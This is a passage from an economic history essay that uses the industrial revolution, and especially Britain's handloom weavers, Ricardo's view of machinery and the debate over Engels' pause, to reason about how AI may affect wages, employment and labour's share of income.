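# The industrial revolution as a guide to what AI will do to human welfare and power

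## What the comparison with the industrial revolution claims

The industrial revolution was the shift to powered machinery and factories that began in Britain about 1760 and spread abroad in the nineteenth century. Powered machines took over work that people and animals had done with muscle and hand skill. No technological change on record is larger, and people who forecast the effects of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) often start from it. "Transformative AI", a common term in these forecasts, means AI that changes the economy and society at least as much as the industrial revolution did.

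In its simplest form, the comparison is that mechanization replaced human muscle and dexterity and AI replaces human thinking, so people who live through AI should expect roughly what people who lived through mechanization got. But those people got very different things. Writers who care about the long run correctly point to two centuries of rising incomes. The Stone Center (2026), a research centre at MIT, also correctly points to England's handloom weavers in the same period, whose wages and working conditions deteriorated once factory weaving machines became dominant.

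### Forecasting from past cases

A reference class is the set of past cases that a forecaster uses to estimate how a new case will turn out. *Beware the 'inside view'*, by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, illustrates why one is useful. In the 1970s Kahneman assembled a team to write a school textbook on judgement and decision making. After about a year he asked each member to write down privately how long the draft would take to finish, and the guesses clustered around two years. He then asked one member, the curriculum expert Seymour Fox, how similar teams had fared. Kahneman recalls that Fox thought about 40 per cent had never finished, and could not name one that had taken less than seven years. Minutes earlier, Fox's own guess had been as optimistic as everyone else's. The team finished the book eight years later.

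Kahneman and his colleague Amos Tversky called the two ways of thinking the inside view and the outside view. The inside view starts from the particulars of the case, such as how many chapters are drafted and how many remain. The outside view starts from how often similar cases turn out one way or another. The forecaster uses that frequency as a baseline, then adjusts it for whatever is special about the case. Fox rated the team slightly below average, so its forecast should have been a little worse than the baseline. Kahneman admits that the near-perfect hit was a fluke. He argues more generally that people who look only at their own plan leave out troubles they cannot foresee, whereas the record of other people's projects already includes such troubles.

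A forecaster still has to choose the reference class. An aircraft belongs to the class of all aircraft, but also to those of its make and its airline's fleet, and each class has its own crash rate. *Multitudinous outside views*, an essay on forecasting, argues that a forecaster needs some prior idea of which events are similar before there is any base rate to consult. Conversable Economist's *Reference Class Forecasting* (2023) quotes Kahneman's advice, which he credited to the planning scholar Bent Flyvbjerg, to look at the statistics for more than one class and think further if they disagree.

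The reference classes for AI are tiny. *A New Industrial Revolution?* (Kishtainy, 2025) counts three earlier waves of "general purpose technology", meaning technology with uses throughout the economy: steam, electricity, and information and communications technology. Three cases make a poor sample, and a forecaster who wants only changes on the scale of the first has just one. Nobody can estimate a frequency from one case, as Fox could from his other textbook teams. But a forecaster can still study causes, by asking what produced each thing that happened to people during industrialization and whether the same cause would be present with AI.

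### The industrial revolution in outline

In the early eighteenth century, British manufacturing was still done by hand, mostly by families in their own cottages, and was comparatively well paid. The economic historian Robert Allen puts British real wages in the mid-eighteenth century among the highest in the world. In *Technical change, globalisation and the labour market*, Allen (2021) argues that these high wages are why the machines appeared in Britain first. A machine pays for itself only where the labour it saves is expensive.

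Cotton spinning was mechanized first. James Hargreaves's spinning jenny, of about 1764, let one worker spin several threads at once. Richard Arkwright's water frame, patented in 1769, ran on a water wheel and moved spinning from cottages into mills. Samuel Crompton's mule followed about 1780. *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* (Acemoglu and Johnson, 2024) reports that spinning 100 pounds of cotton took more than 50,000 hours of work early in the eighteenth century, 2,000 with Crompton's mule, and 300 with the power-assisted mules of about 1795.

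Steam power spread slowly at first. For most of the eighteenth century, steam engines did little except pump water out of mines. Mills began to run on steam in the 1780s, and its use expanded quickly after 1800.

Cheap yarn increased the demand for weavers, so handloom weaving boomed and many former spinners moved into it. From the 1810s, a growing number of factories adopted the power loom. One power loom produced more cloth than 10 to 20 handweavers, according to Knowable Magazine's *What happens to the weavers?*.

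The railway age began in the 1830s. Most earlier inventions had cut the cost of things people already bought, such as yarn, cloth and iron. Railways were a new product, and running them required kinds of work that had not existed. Economists call this work "new tasks", and it mattered a good deal for wages.

At first the spinning jenny was not worth using where labour was cheap, but inventors kept improving mechanical spinning until it was cheaper than the spinning wheel even where wages were low. According to Allen, manufacturers on the Continent then adopted the most advanced version straight away, because no other version was profitable. By about 1840 industrialization had reached continental Europe and the United States, and it reached Japan late in the century. Steel, electricity and mass production drove another wave of growth after 1870.

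### Output, wages and shares

Arguments about who gained from the industrial revolution depend on four quantities, which we can define using an imaginary economy that produces only bread.

If ten workers bake 100 loaves a day, output per worker (or labour productivity) is 10 loaves. An eleventh worker would add only 6, because she would have to share the ovens. Those 6 loaves are the marginal product of labour. Owners who compete for workers will bid pay up to 6 loaves but no higher, because paying 7 would lose them a loaf. If a loaf costs 2 pence, pay settles at 12 pence. The real wage is pay adjusted for prices, here 6 loaves, and it stays at 6 if pay and the price of bread both double. Ten workers at 6 loaves each earn 60 of the 100 loaves, so the labour share is 60 per cent. The owners of the ovens and land get the other 40.

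Now the owners install a machine, and the same ten workers make 150 loaves. The effect on pay depends on how many loaves one more worker would add alongside the machine.

| | Before the machine | With it, one more worker adds 9 | With it, one more worker adds 6 | With it, one more worker adds 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output per worker (loaves) | 10 | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Real wage (loaves) | 6 | 9 | 6 | 4 |
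| Labour share | 60% | 60% | 40% | 27% |
| Loaves for owners | 40 | 60 | 90 | 110 |

Output per worker rises by half in every case. Wages rise by half, stand still or fall by a third.

A common textbook formula for a whole economy's output, the Cobb–Douglas production function, allows only the 9-loaf case. It sets output Y equal to A × K^(1−a) × L^a, where L is labour, K is capital, A is the state of technology and a is a fixed number between 0 and 1. The marginal product of labour is then a × Y/L, a constant fraction of output per worker (six-tenths in the bakery), so wages have to keep pace with productivity. Acemoglu and Johnson object that real economies need not behave this way. Automation, in which machines take over people's tasks, widens the gap between average and marginal product, because a machine that works by itself raises output without raising what an additional worker would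 add. New tasks for workers narrow the gap. The calculation also assumes that employers compete for workers, so where workers have little bargaining power, they may be paid less than their marginal product.

### What happened, and to whom

The best outcome on record is that people in general became richer. Income per head in Britain and Sweden hardly grew from the early fourteenth century to about 1700, despite the invention of the printing press. Since the early nineteenth century it has grown by about 1.5 per cent a year in both countries, according to *From stagnation to sustained growth* (2025), the Nobel Prize's popular account of the work behind that year's economics prize. Over 200 years, that compounds to roughly a twentyfold increase.

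Workers waited a long time for their share of the gains. Allen (2009), in *Engels' pause*, found that British output per worker rose by 46 per cent between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose by 12 per cent. Over the next sixty years, output per worker rose by 90 per cent and real wages by 123 per cent. He named the period of slow wage growth after Friedrich Engels, who described the misery of industrial Manchester at the time. Labour's share of national income fell from about 60 per cent to about half, and the share of profits more than doubled from 20 per cent. This is close to the 6-loaf case in the table. The economic historian Gregory Clark disputes the estimates and concludes that workers' incomes grew faster than output per head, but Allen finds neither Clark's wage series nor his output series convincing.

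Some trades disappeared. At the start of the nineteenth century, a woman could make five meshes of plain lace a minute by hand, and the lace cost 100 shillings a square yard. By the 1850s, steam-powered machines made 40,000 meshes a minute, and lace cost sixpence a square yard, a two-hundredth of the old price. Allen reports that the incomes of hand lace-makers collapsed until even the poorest had no reason to carry on. Handloom weavers, who were a tenth of the male workforce in 1820, also lost their trade. Seeing their distress probably helped change the mind of the economist David Ricardo, who had thought machinery was good for workers.

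Working horses did worse than the weavers. In the twentieth century, tractors and motor vehicles took over their work, and no new tasks turned up for them. A farmer stops keeping a horse when its work is worth less than its upkeep cost, the cost of keeping it alive and able to work. The number of horses in the United States collapsed. The economist Wassily Leontief later suggested that human workers might be displaced in the same way.

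The comparison also covers what industrial countries did to others. European empires are older than the factory. The British East India Company conquered Bengal in 1757, before Hargreaves built the spinning jenny. Allen argues that empire helped cause industrialization, because captive colonial markets raised demand for British manufactures, which raised British wages, and higher wages made labour-saving machines worth inventing. But industry gave nineteenth-century empires steamships and factory-made guns, which most of the peoples they faced lacked. In 1914 and again in 1939, the industrial powers used the same productive capacity against one another.

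So a forecast drawn from this history depends heavily on which group the forecaster thinks people today resemble. If they resemble British workers, they can expect a pause that may outlast their careers, and then large gains for their descendants. Even that is too coarse, because in the decades when weavers' earnings collapsed in Lancashire, the real wages of building workers there rose and those of farm workers held steady. Owners did well almost from the start. Allen estimated in a 2009 paper that the return on capital rose from near 10 per cent in the late eighteenth century to over 20 per cent in the mid-nineteenth.

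Fewer than one in ten British men could vote before 1832, and workers had no legal right to bargain collectively. Acemoglu and Johnson consider both facts critical to explaining why workers did not benefit from early productivity gains. An office worker in a rich democracy today can vote and may own shares through a pension fund, so she starts from a stronger position than a weaver in 1815. She also differs from a horse, which had no property or vote. People in a country that falls far behind in AI might be closer to the colonized than to any of these, and people whose governments fight over AI might be closer still to the soldiers.

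### Why the comparison presses now

As of 2026, machines do a lot of work that until recently required a human mind. Knowable Magazine lists self-driving taxis, software that reads X-rays as accurately as radiologists, and assistants that schedule meetings and draft emails. It also cites an estimate by economists at the International Monetary Fund that AI may affect up to 40 per cent of jobs. AI's economic effects lag behind its abilities. In December 2025 Kishtainy still called its contribution to productivity modest, which fits the view that AI is a normal technology that will take decades to spread. But he expected it to raise productivity sooner than steam did, because societies have become better at putting new technology to use.

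Spinners in the 1780s could move into weaving because machines could not yet weave. Anton Korinek, an economist at the University of Virginia who studies AI, told Knowable Magazine that AI with human-level cognitive abilities would be able to do any cognitive task, which might leave few economic roles that only people can fill. Kishtainy is less alarmed. He cites tests by the economist William Nordhaus, who found most of the conditions for such a break far from met, since much of the economy is physical and includes work such as cutting hair and looking after toddlers. However, Nordhaus used data that predate the present generation of AI, and such jobs are a narrow base for a whole population's wages. If people kept only the physical jobs, their pay would depend on how much the rest of the economy wanted to spend on them. If machines learned those jobs too, people would be more like the horses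 that machines replaced than the spinners who became weavers.

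## Handloom weavers, 1780–1860

Spinning machines raised the earnings of handloom weavers, and the power loom later lowered them, often within a single working life. In 1768 a weaver in Manchester earned about as much as a building labourer. Manufacturers delivered yarn to his cottage, collected the cloth and paid him by the piece. In the 1780s new spinning mills produced more cheap yarn than the existing weavers could use, so manufacturers competed for weavers. The number of cotton handloom weavers grew from about 108,000 in 1788 to 184,000 in 1806. *The Hand-Loom Weaver and the Power Loom* (Allen 2016) estimates that in the good years they earned two or three times a labourer's wage.

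Historians disagree about when handloom weavers prospered. Acemoglu and Johnson date the weavers' "golden age" to roughly 1780 to 1800. Allen calculated the earnings of weavers of ordinary cloth by subtracting the cost of yarn and the manufacturer's expenses from the price of the cloth. By his figures, these weavers earned little more than labourers in the late 1780s, and their best period ran from the late 1790s to the end of the Napoleonic Wars.

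### A slow loom that paid

Edmund Cartwright, a clergyman who knew nothing about machinery, proposed a mechanical loom over dinner in 1784. He had heard of French automata that moved like people, and he reasoned that if a mechanical woman could play the dulcimer, another could weave. His first loom needed two men to work it. He spent about £30,000 improving it but never made a profitable one. William Horrocks of Stockport succeeded with a loom he patented in 1803.

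Horrocks's loom was slower than a good handweaver, who made about 100 picks (passes of the shuttle across the cloth) a minute. The handweaver spent a third of his time setting up and mending broken threads, so Allen credits him with 65 effective picks a minute. Horrocks's loom made 35. But a mill could run it for 12 to 14 hours a day, against about nine and a half in the cottage, and mill owners paid the women who minded it less than handweavers earned. Mills gained further from a dressing machine that Thomas Johnson, also of Stockport, patented in the same year. It coated the yarn with flour paste before the yarn went on the loom, which saved the weaver so much preparation that she and an assistant could run two looms.

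A piece of printer's cloth, a standard cotton 29 yards long, sold for about 279 old pence (279d) between 1800 and 1814, when there were 12 pence in a shilling and 240 in a pound. The yarn cost about 189d for both hand and steam weaving, which left a mill about 90d for everything else. If a woman earning 11 shillings a week, the wage in Allen's costings, minded one of Horrocks's looms for six 12-hour days, she would finish 1.7 pieces. Her wages would take up 77d of the 90d for each piece, and the mill would lose money. If she minded two looms, her wages would come to 38d a piece, leaving 52d for the other workers, coal, flour, the building and the owner's profit.

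Allen calculated the annual return on a mill of 100 power looms, at a time when owners expected to earn 10 to 15 per cent. With dressing machines, the mill would have earned 10 per cent at 36 picks a minute and 15 per cent at 38. At 30 picks it would have lost 11 per cent a year. Horrocks's loom came into commercial use at 35 picks a minute, very near the threshold in Allen's model.

Allen then asked what would have happened if weavers had never earned more than labourers. Handwoven cloth would have been cheaper, at about 249d a piece, and a mill would have had 60d to work with instead of 90d. Even with a dressing machine, a loom would have needed to run at about 64 picks a minute to be profitable. Looms reached that speed only around 1820, after mills had spent years running and improving slower ones. Allen concluded that without the golden age, inventors might never have produced a working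 power loom.

The Irish linen trade offers some evidence that low wages delayed the adoption of the power loom. By the 1840s power looms had driven most cotton handweavers in Britain out of business, and the same looms could weave linen with a small modification. Manufacturers in Ulster still used handweavers, whom they could hire for about a shilling a day. After the Famine, when deaths and emigration had cut the supply of labour, wages rose and Ulster manufacturers adopted the power loom.

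"Never" seems too strong, though. Cartwright spent much of his fortune in the late 1780s, when on Allen's own figures weavers earned about as much as labourers, so high pay can't have tempted him. High pay better explains why a loom as slow as Horrocks's could stay in use long enough for other people to improve it. Effective speeds rose to about 76 picks a minute after Richard Roberts's patent of 1822, 100 by 1836, 130 in the early 1840s and 200 by 1860.

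### How pay fell

The statistician George Henry Wood published the standard series of weavers' pay in 1910. Acemoglu and Johnson use it to report that the average handloom weaver earned 240d a week in 1806, 99d in 1820 and 75d in 1830. A builder's helper in the 1820s made about 27d a day, so he could earn a weaver's 1820 weekly wage in under four days. Cotton factory workers earned about 120d a week throughout 1806–1820. Consumer prices did not fall enough to offset the drop in weavers' pay, and weavers' real wages more than halved over those 14 years.

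According to accounts from near Colne, in Lancashire, a family of six could earn 52 shillings a week in 1814. After rent and the upkeep of the looms, it had nearly 47 shillings for food, clothes and everything else. By 1832 it could earn 12 shillings and had less than 8 left over. Rent and repairs had hardly fallen, so the family had to spend less on food.

Wood also estimated how many people worked in the industry.

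| Year | Handloom weavers | Power-loom weavers | All cotton factory workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1806 | 184,000 | few | 90,000 |
| 1813 | 212,000 | 3,000 | 107,000 |
| 1820 | 240,000 | 11,000 | 126,000 |
| 1831 | 240,000 | 56,000 | 187,000 |
| 1839 | 135,000 | no figure | 259,000 |
| 1850 | 40,000 | no figure | 331,000 |
| 1862 | 3,000 | no figure | 452,000 |

The timing of the collapse in pay makes it hard to blame the power loom for all of it. Piece rates for muslin, a loosely woven cotton, were already falling at Bolton soon after 1800, when almost no power looms were in use. Britain had about 2,400 in 1813 and 14,150 in 1820. At Allen's speeds and on a 12-hour day, the looms of 1820 did the work of some 21,000 handweavers, less than a tenth of the trade. The historian David Landes put the power loom's advantage over the handloom higher, at up to seven and a half to one by the mid-1820s.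 At that ratio, the looms of 1820 could have done the work of over 40 per cent of the handweavers. Even so, cottage weavers still made most cloth after their pay had fallen by more than half.

Overcrowding probably caused much of the early fall in weavers' pay. Weaving was easy to learn and a loom was cheap, so the boom drew in tens of thousands of people, and more kept coming after it ended. There were 56,000 more handweavers in 1820 than in 1806. After 1815 the army also discharged large numbers of men who needed work. Acemoglu and Johnson attribute more of the fall to the power loom, and it surely explains why pay never recovered.

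Weekly wage figures need care because weavers were paid by the piece, and some wove much more cloth than others. Many also worked longer as rates fell, so their hourly pay fell even faster than their weekly pay. By one account, weavers in the golden age worked four days a week for 40 shillings, but by the 1830s they worked 14 to 16 hours a day, six days a week, for far less. The longer hours may have pushed rates down further by adding to the supply of cloth.

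Some of the evidence also comes from people with a reason to exaggerate. Parliament's select committee of 1835 was a response to the weavers' petitions for help. But the historians J. L. and Barbara Hammond found the same decline described by people with little sympathy for the weavers, and Allen's calculation from cloth and yarn prices, which doesn't rely on the petitioners, agrees with contemporary estimates of earnings. The exact numbers are uncertain, but historians agree that earnings collapsed.

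### Why weavers stayed

By 1820 a cotton factory worker earned 25 per cent more than a handweaver, yet the number of handweavers did not start to fall until after 1831. Landes attributed this to the obstinacy of men who would not give up their independence for factory discipline. He seems partly right, since a weaver at home chose his own hours and worked alongside his wife and children. The historian E. P. Thompson wrote that a weaver who went into a mill lost status and became a "hand".

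Most handloom weavers had no other work to go to. Britain's cotton factories added only 36,000 jobs between 1806 and 1820, when there were 240,000 handweavers. Mill owners preferred women and children for many of those jobs because they were cheaper and easier to control. Spinning, the most closely related trade, had already been mechanised. Going back to farming was also hard, partly because enclosure had taken away much of the common land that poor families had once relied on.

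The number of handweavers fell once factories began to hire on a larger scale. Between 1831 and 1839, cotton factories added 72,000 workers and the number of handweavers dropped by 105,000. Nobody knows how many of those weavers found better work and how many grew old or died, because the totals don't track individuals. A man who took up the loom at 20 in 1800 was 51 when the number of weavers began to shrink, and he had spent most of his working life in a trade whose pay fell nearly every decade.

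### Spinners and croppers

Women who spun by hand went through a similar rise and collapse before the weavers did. Spinning for the wool trade expanded for more than two centuries, and Allen estimates that by 1770 it employed most of the women in England. Spinners' wages had risen sharply in the late seventeenth century, and he thinks this made the first, inefficient spinning machines worth using, as weavers' pay later did for Horrocks's loom. Then the price of yarn fell so far that spinning at home was no longer worth doing.

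Accounts of what happened to the spinners differ. The Hammonds reported that trade soon absorbed any labour that spinning machinery displaced, which is roughly true of Lancashire, where a spinner's family could take up weaving. They also reported that many economists of the day expected every later machine to be equally painless. But the women of the southern and midland farming counties had no weaving boom to join, and Allen describes the result as the first large-scale technological unemployment. Farm labourers had to keep their families without their wives' earnings, and many families went from white bread, beef and beer to potatoes and porridge. Commentators blamed these families' poverty on their birth rate. In the 1820s the journalist William Cobbett found Cotswold villages in decay where women had once spun yarn for the blanket makers of Witney.

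The claim that displaced spinners became weavers is only partly true. New work appeared, but often in a different place and for different people. An economist who looked only at Lancashire would have missed the women who lost spinning work elsewhere.

Croppers finished woollen cloth by trimming its raised surface with heavy hand shears. The work took great skill, and they were among the best-paid men in the Yorkshire trade. The shearing frame held the shears in a machine that a less skilled worker could run. Because croppers' skill was scarce, they were expensive to employ, which made the frame worth buying. Croppers were prominent among the Luddites, who broke machines in 1812. Handloom weavers could have expected some time between the machine that helped them and the machine that replaced them, but the shearing frame did the croppers' own task from the beginning.

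### Ricardo changes his mind

David Ricardo was still an optimist about machinery in 1817, when he rejected the economist John Barton's argument that machines could reduce the demand for labour. In 1819 he told the House of Commons that they did not. In March 1820 he corrected J. R. McCulloch, a Scottish economist and admirer whom he suspected of doubting this. Ricardo wrote that if one employer installs a steam engine because it is slightly cheaper than his workers, and wages then fall, the next employer has no reason to buy one. Ishii (2018), in *J. R. McCulloch on the Effect of Machinery*, reports that McCulloch accepted the correction and published an article in 1821 arguing that cheaper goods always create enough demand to re-employ the workers whom machines displace. Shortly afterwards Ricardo published a third edition of his main book, with a new chapter arguing the opposite.

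The chapter "On Machinery" in Ricardo's *On the Principles of Political Economy and Taxation* rests on an example. A capitalist has £20,000, of which he keeps £7,000 in buildings and tools and spends £13,000 a year on wages. His workers produce £15,000 worth of food and other necessities, which replaces the £13,000 and leaves him £2,000 in profit. One year he sets half of them to build a machine. At the end of the year he has a machine worth £7,500 and only £7,500 worth of necessities. He spends his usual £2,000 on himself, which leaves £5,500 for wages the next year. With the machine, a smaller workforce can then produce £7,500 worth of goods a year, enough to replace the workers' wages and pay him the same £2,000.

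The capitalist has lost nothing, but total output, which Ricardo called gross produce, has halved, and the money available for wages has fallen by more than half. Ricardo thought employment depended on gross produce, while the decision to buy the machine depended only on net produce, the part left for owners. Gross and net produce could move in opposite directions. He concluded that the workers' view that machines often hurt them was "conformable to the correct principles of political economy" and not a prejudice.

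Ricardo did not argue for stopping the machines. He wrote that inventions arrive gradually in practice, and that owners who get richer save more and eventually hire more people. He thought a country that discouraged machinery would drive its capital abroad and lose the work. If a machine raised net produce so much that gross produce did not fall, he argued, every class would gain. He also described a farmer who replaces 50 of his 100 men with horses because the food that kept those men yields him more when fed to horses.

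McCulloch was appalled, and wrote to Ricardo in June 1821 that nothing could harm their science more than a famous economist who defended a view one day and surrendered it the next. He complained that disagreement among economists had already led many people to think the subject "a thing of fudge, a fabric without a foundation". On the substance, he argued that a manufacturer buys a machine only if it makes goods more cheaply, and that output could not fall without prices rising.

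Ricardo replied on 30 June, in a letter published in *The Works and Correspondence of David Ricardo*. He granted McCulloch's point about prices but asked what would become of the workers. If machines could do all the work that people do, he wrote, there would be no demand for labour, and "Nobody would be entitled to consume any thing who was not a capitalist". Acemoglu and Johnson quote only the remark about demand for labour, but the words about capitalists matter just as much. Ricardo thought that people without machines, or the money to hire them, would have no claim on what such an economy produced, though he did not suppose it would be poor.

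Economists have argued ever since about what Ricardo meant. Karl Marx's followers took the chapter as the basis for his theory that capitalism keeps a pool of surplus workers. Neoclassical economists such as Knut Wicksell thought Ricardo was wrong, because in a competitive market displaced workers would accept lower wages until somebody hired them, and total output would not fall. Paul Samuelson replied that critics had misread the chapter and praised it for undermining the case for laissez-faire, although he thought Ricardo was describing the short run. The economic historian Joel Mokyr and his co-authors stress that Ricardo expected higher productivity to eventually raise saving and the demand for labour. By 1830 the Oxford economist Nassau Senior was already treating the example as a curiosity, listing it in *Three Lectures on the Rate of Wages* as one of only two cases in which machinery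 could lower the general rate of wages.

It is also unclear what changed Ricardo's mind. Acemoglu and Johnson suggest it was the handloom weavers, since he sat on a parliamentary committee on poor relief from 1819 and must have heard about them. This is plausible, but his chapter on machinery does not mention weavers. Ricardo argues from invented numerical examples, first of a farmer who also manufactures and then of a clothier.

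Ricardo's example doesn't describe what happened in cotton. It requires output to fall, but Britain's imports of raw cotton rose from 26 million pounds a year in the early 1790s to 300 million in the early 1830s. McCulloch was right that cheap cloth would find buyers. He was also right that the industry would eventually employ more people, as the number of handweavers and factory workers rose from 274,000 in 1806 to 455,000 in 1862. But he assumed that displaced workers would soon be as much in demand as before, whereas the average wage of weavers and factory workers combined fell from 200d a week in 1806 to 108d in 1820. Ricardo was right about the weavers' interests, but his example leaves out the reason, which is that an additional weaver can become almost worthless to an employer even while output rises sharply.

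### Young workers in jobs exposed to AI

If AI follows the weavers' pattern, some occupations should first prosper because AI makes a neighbouring task cheap, and then suffer when it takes over their own. The best evidence so far concerns people at the start of their careers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) use ADP payroll records covering millions of US workers up to June 2026. They find no widespread job loss, but employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI is 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with that of their less exposed peers. They find no comparable gap among experienced workers.

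The gap has been growing. An earlier version, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen's *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), put it at 16 per cent and found the losses concentrated in occupations where AI does the task itself rather than helping a worker do it. SIEPR, Stanford University's economic policy institute, notes that other researchers have found similar effects, beginning in 2022, on young workers in the United States and Britain.

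That starting date is a problem for the AI explanation, because OpenAI released ChatGPT only at the end of November 2022. The Harvard economist David Deming told OPB, for *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026), that junior hiring began to decline about six months earlier. He suspects remote work is the cause. A Federal Reserve Bank of New York analysis, also reported by OPB, found that firms are less likely to hire recent graduates into jobs that can be done from home, and that AI did not explain the rise in young people's unemployment. Managers may hesitate to train beginners over video calls. But Erik Brynjolfsson told Fortune (2026) that the pattern held both when he separated out remote work and when he removed the whole technology sector.

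Interest rates may also have weakened hiring. ABC News's *Is AI to blame for hiring woes faced by college graduates?* (2026) reports that the Stanford researchers acknowledged the influence of interest rates in a February follow-up and allowed that AI's effects might have begun at any time from 2022 to 2024. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* concludes that AI is probably not driving the weakness, because unemployment has also risen for young people without degrees, who are much less likely to work in jobs exposed to AI.

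None of these objections explains away the gap. The job market can be weak for all young workers and weaker still for those in exposed jobs, and the Stanford study measures that difference. Remote work and the interest rate rises of 2022 are good explanations for a break in that year, but they explain less well why the gap was still widening in June 2026. Most likely, something else started the decline and AI has since added to it, but nobody knows how much each has contributed.

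If AI is part of the cause, the damage is taking a different form from the weavers'. Their pay collapsed while their numbers held up for years. In the 2025 version of the Stanford study, the adjustment came mainly through employment, and pay changed much less. This is probably because people enter the two kinds of work differently. Anyone with a loom could weave at the going piece rate, so newcomers crowded in and the rate fell for everybody. Someone who wants to be a junior software developer at a bank can offer to work for less, but the bank still has to decide to hire them. The loss therefore falls on people who never get the job, and average wages in the occupation may hardly change.

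Experienced staff are the closer match for the weavers of the 1790s. Brynjolfsson told OPB that AI has less effect on the kind of knowledge senior workers have. A senior developer who checks AI-drafted code resembles a weaver with a supply of cheap yarn, since drafts are plentiful and her judgement is scarce. Payroll data do not yet show a golden age for experienced workers, whose employment has been steady but has not boomed. If one comes, Allen's account of the loom gives a reason to doubt that it would last. Firms that stop hiring juniors will eventually run short of seniors and have to pay more for those who remain, which would make it worth paying for an AI reviewer that is still worse at the job than they are.

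## British wages and health, 1770–1850

The average real wage is a better guide to how British workers fared than the experience of handloom weavers, who were a minority in a collapsing trade. That wage rose so slowly for two generations that many people who worked all their lives during the industrial revolution can hardly have noticed a gain.

Arguments about this slow rise usually start from Allen's figures for 1780–1840, in which output per worker rose 46 per cent and real wages rose 12 per cent. In *The Technology Trap* (2019), the economist Carl Benedikt Frey used them to warn about AI. Historians have since revised some of the figures and still argue about what they mean.

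Allen also split the growth of output per worker into contributions from capital, land and technology. He multiplied the growth of capital per worker by 0.35, roughly capital's share of income, and the growth of land per worker by 0.15, roughly land's share. He credited the remaining growth to technology. The figures below are percentages per year.

| | 1760–1800 | 1800–1830 | 1830–1860 | 1860–1900 |
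|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real wage | 0.39 | 0.00 | 0.86 | 1.61 |
| Output per worker | 0.26 | 0.63 | 1.12 | 1.03 |
| of which technology | 0.19 | 0.69 | 0.94 | 0.89 |
| of which capital | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| of which land | −0.04 | −0.19 | −0.19 | −0.16 |

Land's contribution is negative because the workforce grew faster than the farmed area. Before 1800, wages slightly outpaced output. Then technology improved much faster, and real wages did not grow for thirty years. The exact dates are uncertain because Allen had output estimates only for 1760, 1780, 1801, 1831 and 1860 and filled in the years between.

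### Labour's share and the price of bread

If wages lag behind output, somebody else must be getting the difference. Let s be labour's share of income, w the average money wage, L the number of workers, Y the quantity of output and p its price. Then s = wL / pY, which rearranges to:

w/p = s × (Y/L)

The real wage equals labour's share of output times output per worker. In the bakery described earlier, 60 per cent of 10 loaves gave a wage of 6 loaves. The equation is true by definition, so it holds whether or not employers compete for workers.

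On Allen's headline figures, the real wage rose 12 per cent between 1780 and 1840, while output per worker rose 46 per cent. Labour's share of income should therefore have fallen by about 23 per cent (1.12/1.46 ≈ 0.77), for example from 60 per cent to 46 per cent. Allen reports a smaller fall, from about 60 per cent to around half. When he repeated the calculation at the prices of the time, the share fell from 50 per cent in 1801 to 45 per cent in 1841.

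Part of the mismatch comes from mixing data. In *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution*, Crafts (2020) points out that the 12 per cent comes from an index by the historian Charles Feinstein, but the cost-of-living index Allen used in his own analysis gives 18 per cent. Crafts also recalculated the rise in output per worker by Allen's method and got 39 per cent instead of 46. Together, these corrections imply a 15 per cent fall in labour's share.

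Prices are the bigger problem, because the equation works only if the same price, p, applies to both wages and output. Allen divided money wages by the cost of what workers bought, such as food, fuel and rent, but output figures use the prices of what Britain produced, which included a lot of cotton cloth.

Leaving aside the cost of cotton, suppose a mill worker makes 10 yards of cloth a week, which sell for 20d a yard, and she earns 120d of the 200d. Better machines then let her make 20 yards, and competition between mills halves the price to 10d. The cloth still brings in 200d and she still earns 120d. Her wage now buys 12 yards instead of 6, so it has kept pace with her output, and labour's share is still 60 per cent. But if bread costs what it did before, she can't buy any more of it. The mill owner hasn't gained either, because the benefit has gone to the people who buy cloth.

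Many of those people lived abroad. The price of Britain's exports relative to its imports fell from 196 in 1801 to 109 in 1840, on an index set at 100 in 1880, so the same quantity of exports bought 44 per cent fewer imports. War and bad harvests raised food prices at home, and the Corn Laws, which protected British grain growers, kept them high until 1846.

The product wage is pay measured against the price of output, and the consumption wage is pay measured against the cost of living. Crafts calculated both, using estimates of British output that Stephen Broadberry and his co-authors published in 2015. The changes in labour's share below follow from the equation.

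| 1780–1840 | Rise in wage | Rise in output per worker | Implied change in labour's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allen's headline figures | 12% | 46% | −23% |
| The same, with Crafts's corrections | 18% | 39% | −15% |
| Newer data, consumption wage | 21% | 38% | −13% |
| Newer data, product wage | 44% | 38% | +4% |

Labour's share of income should be calculated using only the product wage, and the fall in the share then disappears. If the starting date is 1770, the share still drops slightly, from 61 per cent to 59 per cent in 1840. Crafts still finds that the share of profits rose from 17 per cent in 1770 to 31 per cent in 1860, almost entirely at the expense of landowners, whose share fell from 22 per cent to under 9 per cent.

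Allen had anticipated an objection about prices. He measured the fall in labour's share from 50 to 45 per cent in the money of the day, which needs no price index, but he relied on older estimates of national income. Crafts's calculation isn't fully independent of Allen's, because he took wages, land rents and the starting value for labour's share in 1800 from Allen. The strongest evidence against a large fall comes from Allen's own later estimates, which he based on social tables. These were lists that contemporaries drew up of how many families each class contained and what they earned. Crafts reports that the estimates put labour's share at 56.6 per cent in both 1798 and 1846.

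Labour's share of income probably fell by far less than 23 per cent, if it fell at all. Workers still waited for a large rise in living standards, because the consumption wage, or what their earnings could buy, grew slowly. In Crafts's figures, average earnings bought only 14 per cent more in 1830 than in 1770. Output per worker grew by just 25 per cent over the same period, so there was little growth to share. Textiles, metals and machine-making, the industries people usually associate with the industrial revolution, employed only 13 per cent of workers even in 1851.

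### Clark's higher wages

Clark thinks workers did better than this. His *The Condition of the Working Class in England, 1209-2004* (2005) found no trend in builders' real wages before 1800. But Crafts calculates that a later wage series by Clark rises 46.5 per cent between 1780 and 1840, more than output per worker grew. If that is right, workers received more than their proportional share of the gains, although Engels described them as living in misery at the time.

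The disagreement is largely about the cost of living. Allen argues that Clark's new price index is better than Feinstein's in some components and worse in others, and that an index combining the best components of both is much closer to Feinstein's. When he replotted his own graph with Clark's index, he found a milder pause in real wage growth.

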